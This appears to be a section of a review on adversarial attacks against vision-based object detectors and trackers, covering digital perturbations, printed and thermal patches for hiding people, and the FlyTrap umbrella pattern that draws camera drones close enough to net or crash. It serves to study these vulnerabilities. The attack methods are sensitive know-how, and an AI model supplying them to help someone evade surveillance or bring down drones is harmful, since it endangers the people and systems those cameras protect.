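A forensic detector gives one result for a picture, whereas an object detector scores many candidate boxes in every frame, and a tracker uses its result from one frame to process the next. An attacker therefore has more places to interfere, but a single error may matter less because another box or a later frame can correct it.

### From candidate boxes to detections

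An *anchor-based* detector, such as YOLOv3, starts with boxes of various shapes and sizes spread across the picture. For each box, the network predicts a correction to its position and size, a probability for every class and, in many models, an *objectness* score, the probability that the box contains any object. A *two-stage* detector, such as Faster R-CNN, first proposes regions that may contain an object, then corrects and classifies only those.

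After the confidence threshold has removed the weak candidates, several boxes usually still surround the same object, so a step called *non-maximum suppression* removes the duplicates. It keeps the most confident box of a class, deletes every other box of that class that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the most confident box still left. The usual measure of overlap is the *intersection over union* (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

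$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0.

Suppose a detector proposes three candidate boxes around a pedestrian, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and the threshold is 0.5. The threshold removes the third box and non-maximum suppression removes the second, so one box remains. If an attacker lowers only the first box's confidence to 0.4, the detector still finds the pedestrian, because the second box survives instead. To hide the pedestrian, the attacker has to get every box's confidence below the threshold.

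Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, sort attacks by the detection step they interfere with. To create a false detection, an attacker raises the confidence of candidate boxes that contain no object. The Daedalus attack also defeats non-maximum suppression by shrinking the boxes. For example, two squares 100 pixels wide, one 20 pixels to the right of the other, have an IoU of 0.67, so a limit of 0.5 would remove one of them. If the attack shrinks both to 20 pixels around the same centres, they no longer overlap and both are kept, so with enough such boxes the detector reports one object as many.

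To make a detector mislabel an object, an attacker raises the probability of a wrong class above that of the right one, without changing the object's bounding box. Cihang Xie and co-workers did this in 2017 with DAG, an early attack on two-stage detectors. A wrong label can look out of place, like a boat in a row of parked cars, so some systems check whether the objects in a picture normally occur together. Later attacks get around such checks by choosing labels that fit the scene, or by relabelling neighbouring objects as well.

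The TOG attack, published by Ka-Ho Chow and co-workers in 2020, has separate versions for hiding, inventing and mislabelling objects, as well as an untargeted one. Another group has attacked speed instead of accuracy. Non-maximum suppression may have to compare every pair of candidate boxes, which takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 boxes but about 50 million for 10,000, so adding many false boxes can slow a system that must keep up with live video.

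### How much detectors lose

Published results for these attacks are hard to compare because researchers used different models, images and limits. Nguyen and colleagues therefore reran five attacks under common conditions on 5,000 photographs from the COCO dataset. They allowed ten gradient steps and, except for the visible patches, a perturbation budget of 10/255. They measured *mean average precision* (mAP), which accounts for both missed objects and false boxes. A box counts as correct only if it has the right class and its IoU with the true box is high enough.

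The untargeted version of TOG did the most damage. With full access to the model, it lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 58.1 to 25.8 per cent and that of YOLOv3 from 52.8 to 21.7. The version that hides objects lowered them to 40.2 and 32.1. Because mAP also depends on false and badly placed boxes, these figures don't show what share of objects vanished from the detections, which an investigator searching for a red van would need to know.

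Ten steps is a tight limit. With that limit, DPatch, a visible-patch attack, reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP by only 6 per cent, but its developers had run it for up to 200,000 steps. Nguyen and colleagues chose the limit because long attacks are impractical against live systems and repeated queries may attract attention. An attacker with a copy of the model and a recorded file faces neither problem. TOG took about 0.85 seconds per picture against YOLOv3 on an old graphics card, so a ten-minute clip at 25 frames a second would take roughly three and a half hours. The white-box results therefore probably understate what an attacker could do to a recording.

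To test attacks without access to the target model, the researchers used EBAD, which computes a perturbation on several surrogate models. They adjusted the perturbation using feedback from another detector, RetinaNet, and then ran more than twenty detectors on the same images. The table shows the percentage of its mAP that each detector lost when the four surrogates were Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3, SSD and FCOS. The names in brackets are the networks that extract the image features. Small objects cover less than 32 × 32 pixels and large ones more than 96 × 96.

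| Detector | Random noise, all objects | Attack, all objects | Attack, small objects | Attack, large objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-101) | 5.3 | 23.3 | 33.0 | 20.9 |
| YOLOv3 (MobileNet-V2) | 2.4 | 9.5 | 15.1 | 8.3 |
| DETR (ResNet-50) | 5.5 | 25.5 | 33.2 | 26.9 |
| RTMDet-L | 3.8 | 9.9 | 23.3 | 8.3 |
| GLIP (Swin-L) | 1.9 | 6.3 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Grounding DINO (Swin-B) | 2.5 | 6.1 | 14.2 | 3.5 |

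GLIP and Grounding DINO, both pretrained on images together with text, held up best. DETR is also fairly modern. It uses a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and doesn't need non-maximum suppression. Its performance still fell as much as Faster R-CNN's, so a transformer alone is evidently not enough to make a detector robust. The newer detectors also learned from more data, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that data from the effect of their design.

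Resistance to a transfer attack is also weak evidence of robustness. The MobileNet version of YOLOv3, an old design, did almost as well in the table as the new ones. But in a separate test on 500 photographs, where the attacker had full access to the detector, it lost 43.4 per cent of its mAP, the largest loss among seven detectors. DETR had the smallest loss, at 8.0 per cent, which is less than a third of what it lost to the transfer attack using the four surrogates. An attacker with full access can also use a transfer attack, so 8.0 per cent can't be DETR's worst case. EBAD was probably badly suited to DETR, and GLIP's modest loss of 14.9 per cent in the same test should be treated with similar caution.

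RTMDet-L lost nearly three times as much on small objects as on large ones. This matters for surveillance, where a person across a car park may be only 20 pixels wide. Some of the gap may not be specific to the attack, since small objects could be more sensitive to any disturbance. Nguyen and colleagues don't break down the random-noise results by object size, so their results can't be used to check this.

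### How a single-object tracker drifts

A typical single-object tracker stores a crop of the target from the first frame, called the *template*. In each later frame, it cuts out a *search region* around the target's last known position and compares the template with every place inside that region. This produces a *response map*, a grid of scores whose peak marks the target's most likely position. Another part of the network then fits a bounding box around the target.

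Searching only a small region saves computation and avoids confusion with similar objects elsewhere in the frame. But each search region depends on the previous box, so if an attack shifts that box, the next search starts in the wrong place, even though the target has not moved.

Take a stationary target with a box 100 pixels wide, and suppose an attack pushes the tracker's box sideways by 3 pixels per frame. After a total shift of $d$ pixels, the overlap with the true box is

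$$\text{IoU} = \frac{100-d}{100+d}$$

as long as $d$ is below 100. At frame 11 the shift is 33 pixels and the IoU is still just above 0.5. At frame 12 it falls to 0.47, and by frame 34 the boxes no longer overlap. At 25 frames a second, that takes less than a second and a half. No single step is larger than the jitter one might expect from an ordinary tracker.

If the search region is 200 pixels wide, the target starts to leave it at frame 17 and is completely outside by frame 50. If the attack stops at frame 30, the region still contains 60 pixels of the target's 100-pixel width, and the tracker may recover. After frame 50, clean footage no longer helps, because the tracker is searching an area that doesn't contain the target.

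### Attacks on single-object trackers

Jia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Object Tracking against Adversarial Attacks*, built an attack, known as RTAA, that exploits this dependence. For every frame, the attack takes the tracker's last box as correct and derives two sets of labels from it. The correct labels mark each candidate in the search region as target or background and give the position of the box. The false ones swap target and background, and move and rescale the box at random. The attack then changes the frame to increase

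$$\sum_n \Big( \big[L_c(p_c) - L_c(p_c^*)\big] + \lambda \big[L_r(p_r) - L_r(p_r^*)\big] \Big)$$

where $n$ runs over the candidates, $L_c$ is the loss for classifying a candidate, $L_r$ the loss for placing the box, and $\lambda$ the weight between them. Asterisks mark the false labels. The sum grows as the tracker's output moves away from the correct labels and towards the false ones. Each frame's attack starts from the perturbation found for the previous frame, so the damage builds up.

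No pixel value changed by more than 10 brightness levels. The table gives results on OTB100, a set of 100 test videos. AUC here is the area under a curve that shows the share of frames in which the IoU exceeds each threshold from 0 to 1. It equals the average IoU over all frames and differs from the AUC used for forensic detectors. The last column gives results for a transfer attack computed on SiamRPN++.

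| Tracker | No attack | Random noise | Full access | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ | 0.695 | 0.667 | 0.038 | – |
| SiamCAR | 0.697 | 0.679 | 0.126 | 0.325 |
| RT-MDNet | 0.643 | 0.559 | 0.131 | 0.516 |
| DiMP | 0.686 | 0.674 | 0.064 | 0.532 |
| TransT | 0.689 | 0.654 | 0.164 | 0.577 |

(For SiamCAR under transfer, the paper's text has 0.352 instead of 0.325.)

SiamRPN++ lost its target completely after 34 frames on average. RT-MDNet and DiMP keep learning the target's appearance during the video, but this did not protect them from the attack. TransT, the only transformer among the five, lost the smallest share of its score, three quarters.

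Tests on another dataset, VOT2019, show that the failures come mostly from trackers drifting off the target, not from poorly fitted boxes. The test software restarts a tracker after it has lost the target for five frames in a row. Between restarts, the score for how well TransT's boxes fitted fell only from 0.600 to 0.595 under attack, but its failure score, which is based on the number of restarts, rose from 0.50 to 2.21. A human operator who re-marked lost targets would have a similar effect, but would be doing much of the tracker's work.

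Attacks made for object detectors did much less damage. When Jia and colleagues tried DAG and Daedalus on the tracker SiamRPN++, its AUC fell by 0.147 and 0.201, compared with 0.658 for their own attack. They point out that a tracker can find its target again after a few frames when an attack treats each frame as a separate image.

Attackers do considerably worse without the model's parameters. IoU Attack, from the same group, queries the tracker repeatedly and uses only the boxes it returns. The attack adds noise, checks how far the overlap with the earlier result has fallen, and adjusts the noise. It lowered the AUC of SiamRPN++ from 0.695 to 0.499, so the tracker still followed its target much of the time. Transfer worked best on SiamCAR, whose design resembles the surrogate's. On RT-MDNet, most of the loss could have come from noise alone.

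An attacker who alters a recording faces a further problem that these tests don't include, because the analyst chooses which target to track and where to start. RTAA computes its perturbation for one target and one search region at a time. A file prepared to make the tracker lose a man in a red coat may not work if the analyst marks the woman beside him or starts twenty seconds later. A single perturbation trained to work on any video avoids this problem, but in Jia and colleagues' tests it lowered the AUC of SiamRPN++ only to 0.401, and the tracker took 316 frames on average to lose its target.

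### Drone trackers that skip layers

Transformers have since become common in tracking, but they need more computation than a small drone can easily supply. Some recent trackers therefore skip layers when a frame looks easy. A *gate* before each optional layer computes a score $g(x)$ from the features $x$ and runs the layer only if the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility*, attacked these gates. If $g(x)$ is close to the threshold $\tau$, a tiny change in the frame can switch a whole layer on or off and make the output jump. They prove that at the threshold, the ratio between the change in output and the change in input has no upper limit. The same is true of any yes-or-no decision made with a threshold, so an experiment is needed to show whether real frames lie close enough to the threshold for a small perturbation to matter.

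They trained a network to generate perturbations of at most 2.5 per cent of the brightness range. One term in its training loss is the average of

$$\eta_k \, l_k$$

over all gates and frames. Here $l_k$ is the score of gate $k$ under attack, measured so that positive means "run", and $\eta_k$ is +1 if the gate was open on the clean frame and −1 if it was closed. Lowering this average closes open gates and opens closed ones. Other terms disturb the features, flatten the response map and keep the perturbation faint.

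On the drone videos of the DTB70 dataset, the attack lowered the precision of the AVTrack tracker from 84.3 to 16.1 per cent. Precision is the share of frames in which the centre of the tracker's box is close to the target's centre. The success score, the AUC expressed as a percentage, fell from 65.0 to 8.2. The attack flipped 89.3 per cent of the gates from the sixth layer on, compared with less than 13 per cent in the earlier layers. Without the gate term, the same method lowered precision only to 52.7 per cent. This is good evidence that the gates are a weakness.

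The gates are not AVTrack's only weak point, however. Liang and colleagues also ran RTAA on the tracker, and it lowered precision to 19.0 per cent although it wasn't designed to flip gates. The newer attack had a clearer lead on some other datasets, such as UAV123, where it lowered precision to 11.6 per cent, compared with 27.3 per cent for RTAA. The system ran at 4.6 frames a second with RTAA and 62.5 with the newer attack, which is enough for live video.

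LGTrack, another tracker of this kind, withstood the attack better: its precision on DTB70 fell from 84.0 to 47.7 per cent. It has gates in only three layers, so fewer decisions can flip. A designer could put gates in fewer layers to gain robustness at the expense of some speed, but LGTrack still lost its target in about half the frames, so it is hardly secure.

### Why false matches last longer than gaps

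Many multi-object trackers, including the face tracker in Benhama and colleagues' system, match new detections to the positions that a Kalman filter predicts. If an object goes undetected, the tracker can keep the object's identity for a while and rely on the predicted position.

Suppose a pedestrian's box is 40 pixels wide and moves 4 pixels to the right per frame. An attacker hides the pedestrian from the detector for five frames. During that time the filter moves the predicted box 20 pixels to the right, so it matches the pedestrian's position when the detections resume, and the pedestrian keeps the same identity.

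Suppose the attacker replaces the true box with a false one that moves 4 pixels to the left per frame. Each false box lies only about 8 pixels from the prediction, so the tracker accepts it and corrects the filter to match. After five frames, the false box is 40 pixels from the pedestrian and no longer overlaps the true one. When the attack ends, a tracker that matches boxes by overlap gives the pedestrian a new identity. The old identity drifts to the left, and the tracker may assign it to somebody else.

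A brief gap in a path does little harm to an investigation, but a false match can split one person's path in two or, worse, join the paths of two people. Trackers that also compare appearance are more likely to detect the error, so some attacks also manipulate the appearance features.

*Higher order tracking accuracy* (HOTA) measures both kinds of failure:

$$\text{HOTA}_\alpha = \sqrt{\text{DetA}_\alpha \cdot \text{AssA}_\alpha}$$

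Detection accuracy (DetA) is high if the tracker finds the right objects, and association accuracy (AssA) is high if each object keeps its identity over time. Both depend on $\alpha$, the overlap a box needs to count as correct, and the final HOTA score averages over many values of $\alpha$. If detection accuracy stays at 50 per cent while association accuracy falls from 80 to 20, HOTA drops from 63 to 32 per cent.

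### Whether a Kalman filter softens an attack

A filter that assumes smooth motion might reject the erratic boxes an attack produces. Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Adversarial Tracking* with four trackers: SORT, Deep SORT, Strong SORT and OC-SORT. All four use a Kalman filter and take their boxes from a separate object detector. The footage came from CARLA, a driving simulator, and the attack ran for 300 frames on each of seven maps.

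The attacker had full access to the detector but ignored the tracker. The attack increased

$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma(c_i)\,\sigma(p_i)}{\sum_i \big[\sigma(b_i^w)\,\sigma(b_i^h)\big]^2}$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence of candidate $i$, $p_i$ its class probability, and $b_i^w$ and $b_i^h$ its width and height. The function $\sigma$ squeezes each value into the range from 0 to 1. The expression grows when boxes become more confident and smaller, the same principle that Daedalus uses to get past non-maximum suppression.

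With YOLOv3 as the detector, tracking accuracy (HOTA) fell from 53–56 per cent to 15–17 per cent. With YOLOv4, it fell to 25–27 per cent. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 8 brightness levels. It took only one gradient step per frame and carried the perturbation over to the next frame, so false boxes were rare at first, and the trackers worked almost normally until the false boxes multiplied.

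Another measure, *multiple object tracking accuracy* (MOTA), is 1 minus the ratio of errors (missed objects, false boxes and identity switches) to true objects. In the worst case it fell to −773 per cent, which means almost nine errors for every true object.

The attack worked on all of these trackers despite the filter. Wu and colleagues did not test it on a tracker without a filter, so how much the filter helped is unknown. It may have removed some false boxes that appeared for a single frame. But a false box that stays in roughly the same place for several frames passes the filter as a parked car would, and the tracker gives it its own identity. The choice of tracker made little difference. With the same detector, the four trackers scored within about two points of each other, while replacing YOLOv3 with YOLOv4 raised HOTA under attack by about ten.

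A much simpler filter, which keeps only vehicles, helped against a fixed perturbation that Wu and colleagues also trained for use on all frames. Most of the false objects this perturbation created were birds in YOLOv3 and chairs in YOLOv4, so the filter discards them. An attacker who knows this can aim for false cars instead.

### Trackers without a separate matching step

Some newer trackers don't use a Kalman filter. They represent each object by a *track query*, a list of numbers that encodes its appearance and motion. In every frame, a transformer updates the queries from the previous frame, along with some unused ones for objects that have just appeared. Each active query yields a box, and an object keeps its identity across frames by keeping the same query. The number of queries is limited.

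In *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026) devised two attacks and tested them on five trackers of this kind: MOTR, MOTRv2, MeMOTR, Samba and CO-MOT. Both attacks require full access. The *flooding* attack turns unused queries into confident false tracks and makes them resemble the tracks of real people, so that the tracker keeps the false tracks and drops the real ones.

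The *memory* attack tries to make the tracker lose the connection between one frame and the next. If $h^t$ is the internal state of a query at frame $t$, the attack lowers

$$\lambda_1 \cos(h^t, h^{t-1}) + \lambda_2 \|h^t\|^2$$

averaged over the tracks. The first term is large when the state still resembles that of the previous frame, and the second when the state still contains a strong signal. With $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ the attacker sets how much each one counts.

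The budget was 8/255, with 50 gradient steps per attacked frame. The table shows HOTA on MOT20, a set of videos of dense crowds with about 150 people per frame. The table also includes Daedalus, an older attack, for comparison.

| Tracker | No attack | Daedalus | Flooding | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTR | 55.1 | 42.1 | 42.6 | 40.4 |
| MOTRv2 | 59.6 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 56.7 |
| MeMOTR | 69.6 | 62.5 | 57.7 | 37.7 |
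| Samba | 62.5 | 59.9 | 46.9 | 54.9 |
| CO-MOT | 64.3 | 33.5 | 33.4 | 49.3 |

The better of the two new attacks lowered the scores of MOTRv2, MeMOTR and CO-MOT by 30 points or more. In MeMOTR and CO-MOT, the rate of identity switches rose more than tenfold. The losses on MOT17, which has about 21 people per frame, were smaller but still serious, at between 13 and 26 points.

On MOT17, the flooding attack caused MOTR to lose track of people's identities, although it still detected the people themselves. Its association accuracy fell from 70.4 to 42.2 per cent while its detection accuracy rose slightly, from 49.9 to 51.4, so a check that only counted the people in each frame would have missed the failure.

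Bouzidi and colleagues argue that attacks designed for older trackers don't work well on query-based ones. The table supports this for MeMOTR and Samba, which have more elaborate memories, but not for MOTRv2 and CO-MOT, where Daedalus did as much damage as flooding. An attacker also has to choose a method that suits the tracker, since the memory attack severely damaged MeMOTR's performance but lowered MOTRv2's score by only three points.

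Attacking one frame can be enough to break every track. In an example with MeMOTR, the flooding attack altered only frame 10. By frame 11 the tracker had dropped everyone, and it did not start tracking people again until frame 25, about half a second later, although all the frames in between were clean. When people reappeared, the tracker treated them as new people. This is a selected example, and the average recovery time may be shorter.

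### What recorded footage leaves out

All these experiments use digital attacks, which can change any pixel of any frame just before the frame reaches the model. A burglar in front of a camera has to rely on something the camera will film, such as a pattern printed on clothing, or on an umbrella if the camera is on a drone. The pattern has to work at different distances and angles and in changing light.

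The camera also alters what reaches the model by adding noise, adjusting the exposure and usually compressing the video. In Eddoubi and colleagues' tests of forensic detectors, JPEG compression removed much of the perturbation from still images. Video compression might do the same, especially to a perturbation that changes from frame to frame.

Bouzidi and colleagues simulated physical interference with a camera. Sound at the right frequency can shake a camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture, and electromagnetic interference can produce coloured stripes. They optimised the blur and stripes within ranges that earlier researchers had measured on real devices. On MOT20, the blur lowered MOTR's HOTA from 55.1 to 36.2 per cent, while the other four trackers lost between 5 and 8 points. The team did not test the acoustic attack on a real camera. Their main results also compare the optimised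 blur with clean footage instead of with ordinary blur of the same strength, so some of the loss could come from poorer image quality rather than from the optimisation.

Recorded footage also doesn't change in response to the tracker's output, and the target usually stays in view even when the tracker fails. A drone that follows someone steers by its tracker's output. If the box drifts to the left, the drone turns left and the person may leave the picture, so the same perturbation could do more harm in flight than on a recording. Other systems react in ways that help the defender. An operator may notice that the box has settled on a lamp post and mark the target again, or a second camera may pick up the person the first one lost.

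## Physical experiments with prints, clothing and cameras

### What a printed pattern has to survive

Printing a pattern shifts any colours the inks can't reproduce, folds in the cloth distort it, and sunlight washes out its contrast. The camera then adds noise and compression.

Distance alone can ruin a perfect print. In the simple pinhole model of a camera, an object of width $w$ at distance $d$ covers

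$$\frac{f\,w}{d}$$

pixels, where $f$ is the focal length measured in pixels. If $f$ is 1,000, a 40 cm print is 200 pixels wide at 2 m and 44 pixels wide at 9 m. A detail of 8 mm shrinks from four pixels to less than one, and the camera blends its colour with the colours around it.

Attackers prepare for all this with expectation over transformation. To hide a person, they look for the pattern $P$ that minimises

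$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[\,c\big(x \oplus t(P)\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a random photograph of a person, $t$ is a random transformation, $\oplus$ pastes the transformed pattern onto the person, and $c$ is the detector's highest confidence that a person is there. At each step the program samples photographs and transformations, pastes in the transformed pattern, averages the confidences and changes the pattern to lower that average. The gradient has to pass back through every rotation or change of brightness to reach the pattern.

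Suppose one pattern cuts the detector's confidence to 0.1 from straight ahead but leaves it at 0.9 from the side, while another cuts it to 0.4 from both. The averages are 0.5 and 0.4, so the program selects the second pattern. With a detection threshold of 0.5, the second pattern hides its wearer from both directions, while the first works only from straight ahead.

The method prepares a pattern only for the transformations sampled during training. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) trained patterns for umbrellas with viewing angles up to 5° off centre, rotations up to 20°, random noise, and random changes in brightness, contrast and colour. In simulation, the patterns tolerated about 10° of misalignment and lost much of their effect at 30°. A pattern's average performance across transformations can also improve while the detector still finds the object in the untransformed image.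 *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts an attack as successful only if it works on the untransformed image.

Many attackers add two penalties to the average. One grows when neighbouring pixels differ sharply, which discourages fine noise, and the other grows when a colour is far from any the printer can produce. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) goes further by building the pattern from up to 4,000 small areas of uniform colour. The program redraws their borders throughout training, so the areas can settle into shapes that survive being scaled down.

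Attacks printed on clothing must also account for folds. For an adversarial T-shirt in 2020, Xu and co-workers modelled them with a thin-plate spline, which bends a flat image smoothly so that chosen points move as they would on moving cloth. A single patch on the chest also goes out of view when the wearer turns round. Hu and co-workers later covered whole garments with a repeating texture, so that a camera sees a usable piece of the pattern from any side.

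### Person detectors

In 2019, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé made the best-known early attack on a person detector, using a printed patch, 40 cm by 40 cm, that a person holds in front of the body. According to MohajerAnsari and colleagues, it lowered YOLOv2's average precision for people from 100 to 25.5 per cent. The starting value is 100 because this kind of test treats the detector's results on unaltered pictures as correct. The 25.5 per cent figure comes from photographs with the patch pasted in. The evidence from real cameras consisted mostly of demonstrations, and Bagley and colleagues find the same weakness in much of the field.

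In November 2025 they proposed a more controlled test. They stood life-sized cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities in a laboratory and showed the patterns on a flat screen in front of the cut-outs, so the pose, place and lighting stayed the same while the pattern changed. They filmed from 2 to 9 m away, up to 45° to either side and up to 20° above and below, and compared each pattern with a black screen and with random noise.

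The new patterns usually lowered YOLOv2's confidence further than the 2019 patch did. The effect tended to weaken with distance, but with large jumps between neighbouring distances. Some patterns still worked at steep angles. Bagley and colleagues report average confidence scores instead of success rates, so their results don't show how often a camera with a given confidence threshold would have missed the person.

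A screen and a cardboard figure also make the attack easier, because neither folds and the screen provides its own light. When real people carried the patterns and moved around, both the old patch and a new one failed in most of the positions tested.

The patterns were even less effective against other detectors. Pasted into photographs, one of them lowered average precision to 22.2 per cent for YOLOv2, 48.9 for DETR and 78.3 for the largest YOLOv5. Random noise alone lowered DETR's to 77.7. Bagley and colleagues tried the physical version on detectors it was not made for and judged the results too poor to report. An attacker who doesn't know which detector a camera uses would face the same problem.

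In April 2026, Yan, Hu and colleagues reported more success in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*. Their attack, TriPatch, lowers the detector's confidence in its candidate boxes, shifts the boxes away from the true position and interferes with the removal of duplicates. When patches were pasted into pictures from the INRIA pedestrian dataset, one made for YOLOv9 lowered that detector's mean average precision to 6.95 per cent, and one made for Faster R-CNN lowered it to 28.4 per cent. Mean average precision stayed below 45 per cent for every combination of training and target detector.

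In the physical test, volunteers wore a 24 cm print at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m from the camera, facing it or turned 30° to either side, with 20 trials for each combination. The attack succeeded most consistently when the wearer faced the camera, and it did better at 1 and 1.5 m than at 0.5 m. A camera on a ceiling or a lamp post is usually several metres from the people it films, farther than the 1.5 m that Yan and colleagues describe as typical of far-range surveillance. At 9 m, the print would appear only a sixth as wide as at 1.5 m. The test is therefore better evidence that the attack would work at a door camera or a ticket gate than on a street.

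Scores for pasted patches are hard to compare across studies, even when the attack is nominally the same. Bagley and colleagues measured 24.97 per cent for the method of Thys and co-workers against YOLOv2, while Yan and colleagues measured 5.66 per cent on pictures from the same dataset.

### The same attack in a file and in the street

Some attacks work almost as well in the physical world as in digital tests. MohajerAnsari and colleagues report that the printed sticker Brown and co-workers introduced in 2017, the first well-known adversarial patch, made classifiers give a chosen wrong label 98 to 99 per cent of the time in digital tests and 93 per cent of the time as a print at 1 m.

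One attack queries a detector for its scores and adjusts the position, texture and size of a patch. In digital tests against YOLOv5, it suppressed detection of the original object in 77.5 per cent of images. The researchers then printed a patch made for one bottle and photographed it under four conditions, at distances of 40 to 54 cm. YOLOv5 labelled the original bottle a chair from the front and a television at a slight tilt. It still labelled two new bottles correctly, with confidences of 0.41 and 0.81, but put the box in the wrong place. The digital tests required the confidence to fall to 0.10 or less, so both transfers failed by that standard.

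Tests with infrared cameras provide the most detailed comparison. A thermal camera records the heat a surface radiates, which depends on the surface's temperature and its *emissivity*, or how readily it radiates. Aluminium foil has a low emissivity, so it looks colder than skin or cloth at the same temperature. In *AdvDyn*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) optimised a coarse pattern of 8 × 6 squares, each either cold or normal, and made it from foil and insulating tape. On their own images, the digital version succeeded 95.59 per cent of the time. They also built an electrically switchable panel of 24 squares that can change its pattern to suit the surroundings. The table shows success rates in physical tests, in per cent.

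| Pattern | Indoors | Open country | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foil, general pattern | 94.45 | 82.42 | 52.78 |
| Foil, made for open country | 93.26 | 91.18 | 31.03 |
| Foil, made for cities | 93.68 | 68.57 | 80.43 |
| Switchable panel, country pattern | – | 82.35 | 41.67 |
| Switchable panel, city pattern | – | 68.63 | 56.25 |

Indoors, the general pattern worked almost as well as in simulation, succeeding in 98.2 per cent of frames at 2 m and 90.1 per cent at 8 m. Making and filming the object therefore reduced success only slightly, and most of the loss came from the background. In the city, buildings with their own heat patterns cut success to about half. A pattern made for the surroundings where it was used recovered much of this loss, but one made for different surroundings did worse than the general pattern.

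The abstract reports success rates of up to 91.55 per cent for switching, but the panel itself never exceeded 82.35 per cent. Its coarser grid may explain part of the gap, since going from 8 × 6 squares to 6 × 4 lowered the success rate by about seven percentage points in the digital tests. The success rate also depends on the detector. In digital tests, the pattern succeeded 81.18 per cent of the time against YOLOv5 on a public dataset, but only 23.95 per cent against the newer YOLOv8.

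Other researchers have used small heated bulbs, insulating garments and clothing with heated patterns that appear only when the wearer switches them on. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, point out that a guard's inspection or a test might reveal nothing wrong with the heated clothing until the wearer switches it on.

### Early physical attacks on trackers

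In 2019, Wiyatno and Xu attacked a single-object tracker with a background texture designed for a poster or screen. When the target passes in front of the texture, the tracker locks onto the texture and stops following the target. In 2021, Ding and co-workers published *Towards Universal Physical Attacks on Single Object Tracking*, which used printed sheets of paper and aimed for a pattern that works on more than one video. One of their aims was to make the tracker's bounding box shrink.

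Neither a letter-size sheet nor a television suits a person under a drone. Xie and colleagues note that the sheet is barely visible from the air and the television is awkward to carry. A third method projects light onto a surface, which requires a flat wall close by and fails in bright daylight. All three methods also target only the tracker's bounding box, not the flight decisions that a drone bases on it.

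### FlyTrap: pulling a drone closer with an umbrella

A camera drone that follows a person usually cannot measure its distance from that person directly, so it relies on the size of the box its tracker draws around them. It stores the initial size of the box, flies forward when the box gets smaller and backs off when it grows. A tracker that reports too small a box therefore brings the drone closer.

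Let the person's height be $h$ and the starting distance $d_0$. The box is then $fh/d_0$ pixels high, and the controller tries to keep it so. Suppose an attack makes the tracker report $s$ times the true size. At distance $d$ the reported height is $s f h/d$, and the drone stops moving when

$$\frac{s f h}{d} = \frac{f h}{d_0}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = s\,d_0$$

With $s = 0.5$, a drone that should stay 10 m away settles at 5 m.

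FlyTrap does this with a pattern printed on an umbrella, which the person opens and points at the drone. The tracker then draws its box around a small part of the umbrella. If the umbrella is $\lambda$ times as large as the person and the box is $r$ times as large as the umbrella, a drone that starts at distance $d_0$ settles at $\lambda r d_0$. For an umbrella 1 m across, a person 1.7 m tall and a box half as wide as the umbrella, a drone that starts at 12 m ends up at about 3.5 m.

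Here $r$ has to be a ratio of lengths. Xie and colleagues define their shrink rate as a ratio of areas but treat it as a ratio of lengths in the proof. A box with half the area and the same shape is 71 per cent as wide, which would bring a drone from 10 m to about 7 m instead of 5 m.

A constant ratio pulls the drone only to a fixed distance. A collision requires the ratio to keep falling as the drone approaches. Xie and colleagues achieve this with a method they call *progressive distance-pulling*, which simulates a series of ever closer views during training and optimises the pattern for all of them. The resulting pattern contains progressively smaller structures. As the camera comes close enough to resolve the smaller ones, the tracker locks onto a smaller part of the umbrella.

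They tested it on four trackers with full knowledge of each: MixFormer, a transformer, and three versions of SiamRPN with different feature-extraction networks. For safety, an operator carried the drone towards the umbrella instead of flying it, starting from seven distances between 6 and 12 m and stopping when the box had regained its original size. A run counted as a success if the drone ended within 9 m (the range of a net gun), 6 m (the range of a known attack that dazzles a drone's cameras) or 0.5 m (a crash). The table also shows a frame score from digital tests, which averages the share of successful frames over many requirements for how small and how confident the box must be.

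| Tracker and pattern | Frame score | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixFormer, ordinary | 42.0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| MixFormer, progressive | 78.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SiamRPN (AlexNet), ordinary | 17.0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| SiamRPN (ResNet), ordinary | 44.3 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| SiamRPN (ResNet), progressive | 50.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SiamRPN (MobileNet), ordinary | 32.1 | 100 | 85.7 | 0 |

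The last column supports the theory well, because only the progressive patterns brought the drone all the way in. The 9 m column is much weaker evidence, because four of the seven runs began within 9 m if the starting distances were a metre apart. The drone was also carried by hand, which left out wind, momentum and the safety checks of a real flight controller, and the person and place were the same as in the training videos. In the digital tests, the average frame score of the progressive patterns fell from 53.6 per cent in familiar scenes to 34.0 per cent when both the person and the place were new. A printed photograph of the target, the simple alternative, scored 12.6 per cent in new scenes.

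### Tests on three commercial drones

Xie and colleagues then flew three commercial drones ten times each, without knowing their software. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 m away. The umbrella brought it within 9 m in six flights and within 6 m in three, and it never crashed. In one demonstration they drew the drone in and caught it with a net gun. The DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1 are designed to follow at about 2 m, so only the crash test applied. The Neo came within 0.5 m in six flights and the HoverAir in eight. These two are very light, and Xie and colleagues suspect that they lack checks on the tracker's state that the Mini 4 Pro has.

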